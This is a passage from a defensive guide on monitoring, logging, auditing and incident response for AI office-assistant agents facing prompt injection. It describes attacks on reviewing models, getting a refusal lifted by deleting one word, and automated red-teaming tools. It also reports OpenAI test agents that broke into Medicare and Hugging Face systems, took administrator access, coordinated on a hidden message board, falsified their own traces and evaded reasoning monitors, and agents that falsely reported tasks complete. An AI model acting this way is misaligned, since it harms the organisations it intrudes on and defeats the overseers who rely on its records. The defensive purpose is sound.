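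A further review of the flagged sessions helps a great deal. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real attacks it receives and clears 95% of the false alarms. The table shows the result for 10,000 sessions, with the tuned system of Zhang, Yang and Xu for comparison.

| Detector | Attacks detected | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false positives | 95% | 100 | 0.9% |
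| 1% false positives, then further review | 85.5% | 5 | 15% |
| 0.1% false positives | 95% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.1% false positives, then further review | 85.5% | 0.5 | 63% |
| Zhang, Yang and Xu, gate and reviewer | 72.8% | 590 | 0.1% |

The extra review removes most false alarms but also dismisses some real attacks. It helps less if both stages make the same mistakes, for example if both mistake a customer's angry email for an attack. The last row may be too pessimistic, since harmless runs in that benchmark probably look more suspicious than ordinary mail.

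Whether these numbers are tolerable depends on how many sessions the agent handles. An office assistant that handles 200 messages a day, each in its own session, would produce two false alarms a day at a 1% rate, and one person could check them. But that person would see a real attack only about once every seven weeks, and might stop looking carefully well before then. A service with 200,000 sessions a day would produce 2,000 false alarms a day, too many to check by hand.

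The share of hostile messages is a guess, because nobody has good data on how often attackers write to such inboxes. If one message in 100 were hostile, about half of the alerts from the detector with a 1% false positive rate would be real.

Buyers should also ask whether a false-positive rate is per action or per session. Anthropic's 0.4% is per action, so if errors were independent, a harmless session of 100 actions would have a 33% chance of at least one wrong block. Adding detectors also increases false alarms. Ten independent detectors that each flag 1% of harmless sessions would together flag almost 10% of them. A deployer who set an alert for every sign in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' long list would probably get more alerts than anyone could read.

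### Blocking, alerting and delay

A detector can block an action, or let it proceed and alert someone. Blocking prevents harm, but every false alarm interrupts real work. Alerting avoids the interruption but may come too late to prevent harm.

There may be little time to stop an attack once an agent is running. In the AgentDojo recordings, at least one of Kekatos and colleagues' five rules flagged something before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks. The warning typically came one tool call ahead, and a person reading alerts would rarely have time to act between one call and the next. In another 17.7%, the first flag came on the harmful call itself, so only a system that could block that call would have stopped the attack. The rules flagged nothing in the remaining 29.9%.

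SANS and AWS recommend circuit breakers, which suspend an agent when some measure crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm. This suits measures that rarely cross the threshold by accident. If every alert in the table above suspended the assistant, it would spend much of its time switched off for no reason. For the office assistant, a reasonable division would be:

- Block an email to an outside address if the assistant has read another customer's record in the same run.
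- Suspend the assistant if it tries to look up more than ten customers for one message.
- Hold a draft for a person if the reviewing model finds it suspicious.
- Send an alert, without stopping anything, if the day's pattern of work differs from the baseline.

Reviewing models also add delay. In Li's tests with a small model on a local machine, the full PRISM system took less than two milliseconds in a typical case, but the slowest 5% of cases took at least 15.8 seconds. A customer would notice that delay in a chat window but not when waiting for an email. If routine replies already sit in the outbox for a few minutes so that staff can cancel them, the reviewing model can check them during that time.

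### Attacks on the reviewing model

A reviewing model is also open to prompt injection, because it reads text that an attacker may have written. Levine and colleagues give the example of a stored conversation containing text that instructs the scoring model to ignore its original instructions and approve an unsafe answer. A model that only scores old conversations has no tools, so the damage is limited to a wrong score, but if a reviewer that decides whether an email can be sent wrongly approves one, the email goes out.

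One way to protect the reviewer is to keep outside text away from it, as Anthropic does by withholding tool results. But the reviewer then can't detect when a hostile email prompted the agent's action. Zhang, Yang and Xu shorten ordinary tool results but keep messages from other agents in full, so an injection that one agent passes to another would still reach their reviewer.

Attackers can also exploit refusals. In one case, the provider refused to process the trace because the task asked the agent to take screenshots "silently", and removing that word prevented the refusal. If refusals are treated as detections, as Zhang, Yang and Xu recommend, an attacker who learned which words cause them could shut down the assistant by putting those words in ordinary mail. Ignoring refusals would be worse, because the same words would let an attack through without review.

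OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could sometimes evade monitors that read its reasoning when testers pushed it to. A model's written reasoning is therefore not dependable evidence by itself, and the reviewer should compare it with the agent's tool calls and the results it received.

Neither Li nor Zhang, Yang and Xu tested their systems against adaptive attacks. Other detectors did badly against such attacks, so the reported detection rates are probably upper limits against a determined attacker. The reviewer's approval should never override a fixed rule, such as one about recipients, because an attacker can't use persuasion to change how the rule is applied.

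## Keeping records and auditing the agent and its safeguards

Detectors miss some attacks, and a company may learn of one only when a customer asks how a stranger got her address. The company then has to find out what the assistant did, on whose behalf, and whether it did the same to other customers. It can do this only if it was already keeping suitable records. An audit, which periodically checks that the safeguards still work as the deployer believes, needs the same records.

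### What a record must contain

A good log lets an investigator who has never seen the assistant reconstruct a single action. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of the ways attackers can reach agents, recommends logging prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls, policy decisions and costs, with synchronised clocks and an identifier that links the steps of a run. The log should also hold fingerprints of the prompts, policies and tool lists in force, so that an investigator can tell months later which instructions the assistant was working under.

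The table shows a complete entry for the office assistant's reply to message 4471.

| Question | Entry 48,213 |
|---|---|
| When, and in which run? | 6 October 2026, 09:19:10; run 7731, step 3 |
| Who asked? | Maria in customer support, signed in as herself: "answer message 4471" |
| Under whose authority? | Grant 1182, which Maria approved on her phone at 09:13; one lookup and one reply; expires at 09:28 |
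| Which versions? | Model release of 22 September; harness 4.2; fingerprints of the standing instructions, policy and tool list |
| What had the assistant read? | Message 4471 from r.osei@example.com (outside, untrusted); the delivery date in her customer record |
| What did it call? | The sending tool, to r.osei@example.com, with no copies or attachments; fingerprint of the text |
| What did the controls decide? | The policy allowed it under rule 4; the reviewing model found it benign; it waited in the outbox for five minutes and nobody cancelled it |
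| What did the tool return? | "Sent" |
| What changed? | The mail server accepted one message for one recipient at 09:19:09; the server's own message number |
| Where does it belong in the log? | Fingerprint of entry 48,212; fingerprint of this entry |

The harness should also write a short entry when the model first requests the email, so that a crash before the email goes out still leaves a record.

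If a person approved the action, the entry should include what that person saw. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions aren't enough for high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear delegation or from oversight that nobody really exercised. An entry with only the word "approved" doesn't show whether the person read the whole email or clicked a button under a one-line summary.

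### Why the agent's own account is not enough

In *Agents of Chaos*, agents sometimes reported tasks as complete when they weren't. An agent's final report and written reasoning can be unreliable because they come from the same model that made the mistake or followed the attacker. Zhang, Yang and Xu point out that a compromised agent may also deliberately record misleading reasoning. In their design, agents can send entries to a separate logging system but can't read or change the entries there. This protects entries once they are sent, but an agent can still send false ones.

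The harness's record of tool calls is better evidence than the agent's own account, because ordinary code writes it. But it contains only what the harness requested and what the tool returned. For example, the blind copies that the email tool postmark-mcp sent to an attacker would have appeared only in the records of the service that delivered the mail.

The "What changed?" row therefore has to come from the affected system. The company should collect it through a separate read-only account on the mail server, not through the assistant's email tool. The company can also compare the mail server's totals with the log's every day. If the server sent 203 messages from the assistant's account and the log contains 201, someone should look for the two missing from the log.

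### A three-entry hash chain

An attacker who gets into the company's systems may try to edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, a change of one character gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to find another text that matches. Each entry's fingerprint covers the entry's text and the fingerprint of the entry before it:

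*h*₁ = H(entry₁)

*h*₂ = H(*h*₁, entry₂)

*h*₃ = H(*h*₂, entry₃)

Here is a log of a successful attack, with invented fingerprints that are much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read message 4471 | None | 9c41 |
| 2 | Looked up all customers | 9c41 | 27be |
| 3 | Emailed records@collector.example | 27be | e05d |

Suppose the attacker changes entry 2 to "Looked up r.osei@example.com". Its fingerprint is now 5a13, which doesn't match the 27be stored beside it. If the attacker replaces the stored fingerprint too, entry 3 still contains 27be as the previous fingerprint. Correcting entry 3 changes its own fingerprint from e05d to, say, b8f2. If the company copied e05d to another machine before the edit, the mismatch reveals the change. Deleting or reordering entries also causes a mismatch.

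Without that copy, an attacker who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint, and the altered log will look intact. The attacker could also remove the last few entries and leave a shorter but valid chain. This is why Dehghantanha recommends keeping hash-chained logs on a separate system. If the company copies the latest fingerprint once an hour, an attacker could still remove up to an hour of entries unnoticed.

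When the chain matches a copied fingerprint, the company knows that every entry up to that point has the same text and order as when it made the copy. It doesn't know whether the entries were accurate or whether every event was logged. For example, if a background script sends out a file without a tool call, the harness log has no entry for it and the chain stays valid. To find such an event, the company needs another source, such as the mail server's totals or a kernel monitor.

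### The privacy cost of full logs

A log with the full text of every email and record the assistant has read is a second copy of much of the customer database. Engineers can often access it more easily than the original, and it would be a good target for an attacker. Dehghantanha recommends masking credentials, collecting as little as possible, restricting access and setting clear retention periods. However, an investigator usually can't explain a prompt injection without the attacker's wording, so removing all message text would make the log much less useful.

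The company can keep identifiers, decisions and fingerprints of the texts in the chained log, and put the texts themselves in a separate encrypted store. Software deletes each text after, say, 30 days unless a monitor raised an alert about the run. Opening a text requires a second person's agreement and creates a log entry. The deletions don't break the chain, because it covers only the texts' fingerprints. If a customer later supplies her copy of a deleted email, the company can compare its fingerprint with the one in the log to check whether it is the same text.

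Fingerprints don't make short, predictable data anonymous. Anyone with a list of customers' addresses can calculate the fingerprint of each one and look for matches in the log. Using a secret key to calculate the fingerprints prevents this as long as the key stays secret. Because of the 30-day limit, a company that discovers an attack after two months may know which message caused it but not what the message contained.

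### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The article specifies minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, which must record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Deployers of other high-risk systems have to work out which events are relevant.

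Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises a similar duty for deployers. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover a particular AI system.

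These duties don't apply yet. An amending act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July. The National Law Review reports that it entered into force three days later and moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in education and employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An assistant that answers questions about deliveries is probably not high-risk under the Act, but one that screens job applicants probably is.

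### An audit in order

1. **Inventory.** List every agent with its owner, model, tools, credentials, memory files and schedules. Then compare the list with the credentials the identity service has issued and the bills from model providers, because agents that nobody registered often show up there.
2. **Permissions held against permissions used.** Take the last 90 days of logs and mark each permission the agent used. If the office assistant can send attachments but never has, remove that permission. Frequent use doesn't show that a permission is necessary, so the auditor should also ask whether a narrower one would do.
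3. **A sample of traces.** Read every run in which a control blocked something, a person refused a request or a monitor raised an alert. Add a random sample of the rest, and check each trace against the mail server and the customer database. If a fault affects 1% of runs, a random sample of 30 has only a 26% chance of including one, while a sample of 300 has a 95% chance.
4. **Attempted attacks.** Review the code for flaws and attack the assistant through every route in the threat model.
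5. **Recovery drill.** Start a harmless incident without warning the people on duty, and measure how long they take to stop the assistant. Dehghantanha calls this the time to contain and recommends reporting the slowest cases as well as the median. If the assistant may send 60 emails an hour and staff take seven minutes to stop it, about seven emails could go out. Then restore a deleted record from the backup.
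6. **Findings and retest.** Give each finding an owner and a date. After the repair, run the attack that exposed the flaw again, along with variations on it, and add all of them to the regular tests.

This order saves work because an auditor who starts with attacks may spend days testing an agent that the company would have switched off after the inventory, or a permission that nobody needs.

### Code review with AgentLens

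Ordinary code scanners report many suspicious lines that no attacker can reach. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, built a tool that tests whether someone could actually exploit a weakness:

1. It reads the agent's code and settings and builds a graph of the components, with links wherever data or control passes between them.
2. It marks components that may have weaknesses, using public reports of similar flaws and its own scan. It also adds the agent's existing safeguards to the graph.
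3. It searches for paths from places where outside content enters to dangerous operations, such as running a command.
4. For each path, a language model writes an attack and places it in a realistic conversation of up to five turns.
5. It runs the conversation on the real agent and checks for an actual security violation.

AgentLens found 70 paths in five open-source coding agents and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, 12 of which now have CVE numbers (public identifiers for known flaws). It took about 40 minutes per agent. In Aider, one of the five, it confirmed eight vulnerabilities, compared with three for a tool that only reads code and none for one that runs automated tests with single prompts.

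Lv and colleagues also tried AgentLens on a version of OpenClaw with 20 known vulnerabilities. It found 15 and raised no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, the model AgentLens used, found at most two on its own. Because AgentLens missed a quarter of the flaws, a clean report wouldn't show that a harness is sound. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in the five coding agents. Most of the evidence concerns coding agents.

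The number of vulnerabilities is also less informative than their details. In one Aider case, a project's documentation gave an internal cloud address as the location of some technical notes, and Aider requested the address without checking where it led. But the test conversation also asked Aider to fetch that address, and Aider asks the user to confirm before it fetches anything, so an outside attacker would have needed the user's help. An auditor should read the details of each attack path to determine who could use it.

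### Automated attacks with AutoRedClaw

Even if an agent's code is sound, its model can still follow instructions in a hostile email, so auditors also need to test how the agent behaves under attack. Writing realistic attacks by hand is slow. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) automates this work for OpenClaw and similar agents that keep instructions and memory in files.

For each case, a language model writes an ordinary user task, an attacker's goal, the necessary files and web pages, and a test for success. Software discards cases where the agent would never encounter the hostile text or where the success test would pass before the agent starts. A trial run then shows whether the attack can work. The success test checks the state of the system, such as whether a file still exists, rather than what the agent reports.

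Some attacks try to plant hostile text in the agent's files through outside content. Others start with the text already in place and test whether the agent acts on it. After 1,500 generated cases, 20.1% of the planting attacks and 46.1% of the others had worked against OpenClaw, for no more than $0.10 per successful attack. Gadgil and colleagues gave no rates for planting text from outside, so the 20.1% rate fills that gap. It is high enough to be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

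Li, Hu and colleagues then selected 330 cases as a fixed benchmark and ran them on seven harnesses. The table shows results for the six they tested with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Harness | Hostile text planted | Agent acted on planted text | User's tasks completed in the planting cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 62.0% | 69.3% | 76.0% |
| NemoClaw | 60.0% | 68.0% | 76.0% |
| Nanobot | 56.7% | 62.0% | 73.3% |
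| Claude Code | 26.7% | 21.7% | 56.7% |
| ZeroClaw | 18.7% | 30.0% | 75.3% |
| SeClaw | 6.0% | 12.0% | 50.0% |

Every row uses the same model, so the differences come from the harness, and an audit of the model alone would miss them. With this model, ZeroClaw completed almost as many tasks as OpenClaw in the planting cases and let through less than a third as many attacks. Li, Hu and colleagues conclude that the two safest harnesses, SeClaw and ZeroClaw, lose a lot of usefulness, which is true of SeClaw but not of ZeroClaw in these cases.

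The benchmark draws on attacks that had already worked against OpenClaw with another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the high rates don't estimate how often a real hostile email would succeed. When the attacks were repeated on that same combination, the planting attacks worked only 81.3% of the time and the others 90.7%. An auditor who tries each attack once can therefore miss one that usually works.

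The results also show how quickly a fixed list of attacks becomes outdated. Attacks from the older benchmarks AgentDojo and AgentDyn succeeded no more than 1% of the time against Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, while over 60% of the new planting attacks succeeded against both models in OpenClaw.

### When no attack succeeds

Suppose an auditor makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

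(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

The true rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%. When none of a large number of attempts *n* succeeds, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/*n*, so an auditor who wants to rule out a rate above 0.1% needs about 3,000 attempts without a success. A single success in 300 attempts would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The limit applies only to attacks like those the auditor tried, on the version tested. If all 300 attempts use the same wording, the results are strong evidence about that wording and almost none about others. The limit also doesn't cover adaptive attacks. An audit report should therefore describe the attacks alongside the limit.

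### Limits that block a release

Because agents change often, the company should rerun its test attacks after every change to the model, harness, instructions, tools or policy. Dehghantanha proposes several measures for these tests but doesn't report values for any real agent. The unsafe action rate is the share of test scenarios in which the agent breaks a policy. The policy adherence rate is the share of all its actions that follow policy. If an agent takes ten actions in each of 100 scenarios and breaks a rule once in each of five scenarios, its unsafe action rate is 5% and its policy adherence rate is 99.5%. A buyer should ask a supplier for the unsafe action rate, because harmless actions raise the policy adherence rate.

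Dehghantanha suggests blocking a release if the unsafe action rate rises by more than two percentage points on any attack route, with 100 trials per route as an example. With so few trials, chance would often decide the outcome. If the true rate is 5% before and after a change, the measured rate will still rise by more than two points about a fifth of the time. With eight such routes, the rule would block more than four in five harmless releases. It would also miss a real doubling, from 5% to 10%, about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 trials per route, the rate of false blocks on each route would fall to about 2%.

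A rule that compares each version only with the last one also lets the rate creep up. Ten releases that each add 1.5 points would all pass, and the agent would end up 15 points worse. The company should compare each version with a fixed version it has accepted. For irreversible harm, such as sending a customer's record to a stranger, a single confirmed success should block the release whatever the average is.

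The company should hide some test attacks from the developers and change them from time to time, or the agent may improve only against the attacks the developers know about. The agent must never grade its own results.

### Testing the live arrangement

A test copy of the assistant may differ from the live one in its permissions, its firewall or whether its monitor is switched on. Decoys allow the company to test the live system safely. A decoy is a realistic but invented customer record, with an address that belongs to the company and that no normal work should involve. If the address appears in an outgoing email or a lookup, the monitor raises an alert. In a simulation, Zhang, Yang and Xu similarly used a marked string to detect whether a secret key had leaked. They also checked for common ways of disguising the string, since an attacker could have the agent encode it first.

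Decoys catch bulk theft well but often miss small thefts. With 20 decoys among 10,000 records, an attacker who takes 50 records at random has about a 10% chance of taking at least one decoy, and an attacker who takes 1,500 has a 96% chance. Legitimate work such as a monthly export will also include decoys, so the monitor needs an exception for it.

An auditor can use a decoy customer record to test the whole chain of defences at once. The auditor emails the live inbox from an outside account, with hidden instructions to send the decoy record to a test mailbox, so no real customer is harmed if the attack works. If the attack fails, the log should show which control stopped it. If the model refused before any control came into play, the auditor still doesn't know whether the controls work, and should test them by making the forbidden tool call directly. The auditor should also note whether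 the alert reached a person and how long that took.

### Internal and independent auditors

| | Internal auditor | Independent auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Main advantage | Knows the system and can test every release | Has no stake in the design or the launch date |
| Main weakness | May be checking their own work, or that of a manager | Sees the system occasionally, and may see only what the company chooses to show |
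| Access for code review | Source code, prompts, settings, tool definitions and safeguards | The same, under a confidentiality agreement |
| Access for traces | Read-only access to the log, with message texts on request | The same, plus the right to choose the sample and to get records directly from the mail server and database |
| Access for attacks | A faithful test copy, and the live system with decoys | The same, with written permission and a contact who can stop the test |

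AgentLens assumes an internal auditor because it requires the agent's code, its settings and a controlled copy to run. A deployer that buys a closed product can't provide all of these, but it can ask the supplier for an independent review of the code and have its own staff test the permissions, logs and live behaviour. The contract has to include the right to audit, which is particularly important for schools.

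An independent audit also applies only to the version the auditor saw. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a certificate that ties one version of an agent to its test results, with a verdict of approved, conditional or rejected. Software can check the certificate before it allows the agent to run. In a trial at a Vietnamese bank, the tests exposed a setting that removed accents from Vietnamese names and had caused an agent to miss two matches on a sanctions list. But in the main experiment, the generated test scenarios covered only 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, so an approved verdict means little unless the certificate also lists what the tests left out.

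At most companies, internal staff can run the regular attacks after every change, and an outsider can repeat the full audit once a year and after any major new permission. The outsider should also rerun a few of the internal tests, because a test that always passes may have stopped working.

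## Responding when an agent has been compromised

An AI office assistant that passed its last audit can still follow instructions in a hostile email. The people on duty will have little time to think, so the company should write down the response steps, in order, beforehand. The same order applies whether an outsider hijacked the agent or the agent exceeded its authority on its own, because at first nobody may know which happened.

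### The order of work

Suppose the mail server reports that the assistant has just sent a decoy customer record to an outside address.

1. Stop new actions. Pause the harness, hold everything in the outbox and turn off any schedule that could start another run.
2. Revoke the assistant's credentials and end its open sessions, which may keep working after a password changes. Use an administrator account that the assistant has never held.
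3. Block egress from the assistant's machine, except for the connection that carries logs to another machine.
4. Preserve the evidence. Copy the machine's disk and memory, the assistant's notes and instructions, its scheduled jobs and its queued messages. Suspend routine deletion too, or software may wipe the container after the task and erase message texts after 30 days.
5. Find what the assistant read and changed. Start with the mail server's and the database's own records, then work back through the log to the first input that could have caused the behaviour.
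6. Undo what can be undone. Restore deleted records from the backup and cancel queued emails.
7. Tell those affected. This should begin as soon as the company knows that something happened, while steps 4 to 6 continue.
8. Restart with less access than before.

### Containing on four layers at once

The first three steps should happen together. Help Net Security reports that SANS and AWS advise containing an agent on four layers at once. The table applies these layers to the office assistant.

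| Layer | Action | What could continue without it |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials and sessions | Revoke mail and database tokens and end sessions | An attacker uses a copied token from another machine |
| Network | Block egress | A background script sends out files it has already collected |
| Tools and state | Disable lookup and sending; freeze notes, schedules and queues | A scheduled run starts and overwrites notes that investigators need |
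| Data | Restrict access to customer records and log every read | Another agent with the same access repeats the theft |

An agent can gain a lot of access while staff work through the layers one by one. In the attack on Hugging Face described below, agents went from running code on one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. The company should therefore prepare one script that does all four steps at once, and keep it where the assistant can't reach it.

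### What differs from an ordinary breach

Zhang and colleagues, who argue for continuous threat monitoring, point out that ordinary software usually fails with clear symptoms, whereas attacks on language models often cause failures that depend on context and are hard to characterise. The cause may be one plausible sentence in an email, which a virus scanner would not detect. These differences affect the response in four ways.

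First, the hostile instruction may survive the clean-up. It could be in the assistant's notes, an instruction file, a scheduled task, a draft reply or a free-text field in a customer record. It is also still in the inbox, so an assistant that restarts and reads its unanswered mail may be hijacked by the same message again. The company should move that message somewhere the assistant can't read it, and restore the notes and instructions from a copy made before the message arrived. The fingerprints in the log show when the instruction files last changed.

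Leftover credentials can have the same effect. On 19 July, OpenAI agents running a different model recovered a signing key that earlier agents had left in a shared store and used it to issue themselves new administrator passes, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident. Revoking the old passes would not have kept the agents out, so responders also need to replace any key that can create new credentials.

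Second, other agents may have acted on the instruction. If the assistant passed a summary to a supplier's agent or saved a file that another agent reads, the company has to check those agents too. It should be able to list every recipient from the log. Until someone has checked them, each should lose access to the tools that could do the most harm.

Third, the same input may not reproduce the behaviour. If an email hijacks the assistant once in 20 tries, there is about a 60% chance (0.95^10) that ten reruns in a row will be harmless. It would take 59 harmless reruns to rule out a rate that high at the 95% confidence level. Investigators also need the same model version, tools and notes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved and reproduce their behaviour in similar situations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging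 Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A deployer that rents its model should ask the provider at once to keep that version available.

Finally, stopping an agent partway through a task can do damage. Suppose the assistant is merging two records for the same customer and is shut down after deleting the old record but before saving the new one. The harness should therefore record which steps of a task have finished, and tools should make linked changes together or not at all. When staff stop the assistant, they should list its unfinished tasks and complete or reverse each one by hand, because restarting it to finish them would let a possibly hijacked model act again.

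### Three response times

Three measurements describe how quickly an organisation responds:

- Time to detect runs from the first unauthorised action until someone recognises that an incident has occurred.
- Time to contain runs from that recognition until the agent can do no further harm.
- Time to notify runs from that recognition until the affected party hears about it.

An organisation that detects an incident late can still report a short time to notify, so it should also report the total time from the first action to the notice.

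Two cases from 2026 have enough published dates to estimate some of these times. In both, OpenAI's test agents broke into other organisations' systems while working on assigned tasks, without being hijacked by an outsider. The agents were running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Documents that the Australian government released in November, covered in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, give this sequence in eastern Australian time:

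| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of past runs |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's security staff find the email |
| 15 September, 6 pm | The agency takes the portal offline |
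| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident |

OpenAI took up to 55 days to detect the access and then at least four weeks to notify the agency, a total of just under 83 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* dates the access to 18 June and the notification to 10 September, which are 84 days apart, but it was already 19 June in Australia when the agent got in.

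The notice was also slow to have any effect. OpenAI had sent it to an address for security tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours, and the portal stayed online for more than five and a half days after the email arrived. SANS and AWS propose measuring "attack surface minutes", or how long a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it. The portal's weakness was open for about 127,000 minutes, counting only from when the agent gained access.

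OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. But the agent had created a small test file on the server, so Services Australia needed to look for changes as well as stolen data. The agency checked OpenAI's account against its own logs.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked it while trying to get better scores on a security test. These times are in UTC:

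| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The last attacker action that Hugging Face later recovered |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI reports unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs |
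| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |

The time of the last recovered action comes from Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the other times come from OpenAI's report.

OpenAI took about nine days to recognise what its agents had done to Hugging Face, and then notified the company the same day. By then the attack had been over for almost a week, so nothing OpenAI did on 19 or 20 July could have contained it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says only that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests that detection took roughly two to five days.

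The 19 July alert concerned a later attack, on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the runs, and in that time agents read 956 stored secrets and created an administrator account. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the model family by 23 July, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. A company needs an inventory of running copies to know when containment is complete.

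Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that there had been earlier chances to act. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using a shared software server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. When the server failed a week later, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it, but OpenAI's incident-response leaders still didn't know about the message board. Stopping the June run might not have prevented the July attack, which came from runs launched later, but an open entry in a shared incident log could have prompted someone to look for the message board again.

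### Working through the evidence

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 attacker actions, too many for people to read in an emergency. It used language models to sort them, but the commercial services it tried first rejected the attack commands. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs away from third parties. The company advises others to choose and test such a model before an incident.

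An agent's trace may also be false. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. In roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, agents had successfully falsified parts of the record, for example by running a different command from the one shown. The falsifications were small, but they are another reason to start with the affected system's own records. Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so their counts are approximate.

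### Telling those affected

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had delayed its Medicare notice to learn more facts first. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. In such a case, the affected party can't start its own investigation until the agent's operator notifies it.

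Hugging Face, by contrast, published its notice while it was still working out whether the attackers had reached customer data, and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. An early notice can contain mistakes, but the sender can correct them. For the office assistant, a first notice to a customer should cover what the company knows, what it is still checking, what the customer can do now and when the next update will come.

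The notice should go to a named person by phone as well as by email. The company also needs its own security address that a person reads every day. If outsiders can report problems only to the shared inbox, the compromised assistant may be the first to read their warnings.

OpenAI says it has since become faster. Kwon told the inquiry that alarms now go off when a model in training uses the internet in ways it shouldn't, and that the company had notified the New South Wales government of another incident within 48 hours (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

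### Automatic shutdown

A circuit breaker can suspend an agent within a second or so of an alarm, but people take much longer. Under OpenAI's new process, monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. If the teams who receive a severe alert can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. That rule is stricter than the judgement OpenAI's staff made on 27 June, because doubt now leads to a pause. But a hijacked office assistant sending 60 emails an hour could still send 60 before the deadline, or 600 overnight if nobody is on duty for ten hours.

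OpenAI claims, in hindsight, that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI is also working on software to end a test run if nobody responds.

The cost of an automatic stop depends mostly on how many alarms are false. Let *q* be the share of alarms that are real, *L* the harm that an immediate stop prevents in a real attack, and *C* the cost of stopping for no reason. Stopping automatically is worthwhile when

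*qL* > (1 − *q*)*C*

If only 1% of alarms are real, *L* must be at least 99 times *C*. The office assistant could easily meet that condition, since a false stop delays a few replies while a justified one might protect hundreds of customers. A payroll agent might not meet it, because a false stop on payday could leave staff unpaid.

The deployer can reduce *C* by having the breaker disable less of the assistant. For most alarms, the breaker could disable the sending tool and let the assistant keep drafting replies, so that a false alarm causes only a delay. It could reserve a complete shutdown for rare signs of compromise, such as a decoy record in an outgoing email.

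Stopping a compromised agent instantly may still be too late to protect the first record it accesses. *AI Agent Threat Response* (McDaniel, 2026) points out that an agent misusing a valid credential can look normal until a later step reveals the danger.

### Restarting with less access

OpenAI's first restart after a compromise failed to keep its agents off the internet. After finding the compromised software server on 5 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the weakness it had found and resumed its security tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. They later exploited a separate, previously unknown weakness. After the second compromise, OpenAI at first blocked all outgoing connections from the research environment and removed the software server from it.

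The office assistant should likewise restart without the access that made the damage possible, even if the company believes it has fixed the cause. It could begin with new credentials and clean notes, and only draft replies for staff to send. After a week of ordinary mail, it could regain permission to reply to the original sender. It should regain broader lookups only if someone can show they are needed. Before each step, staff should retest a copy of the assistant, as they would after an audit finding.

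### A one-hour rehearsal

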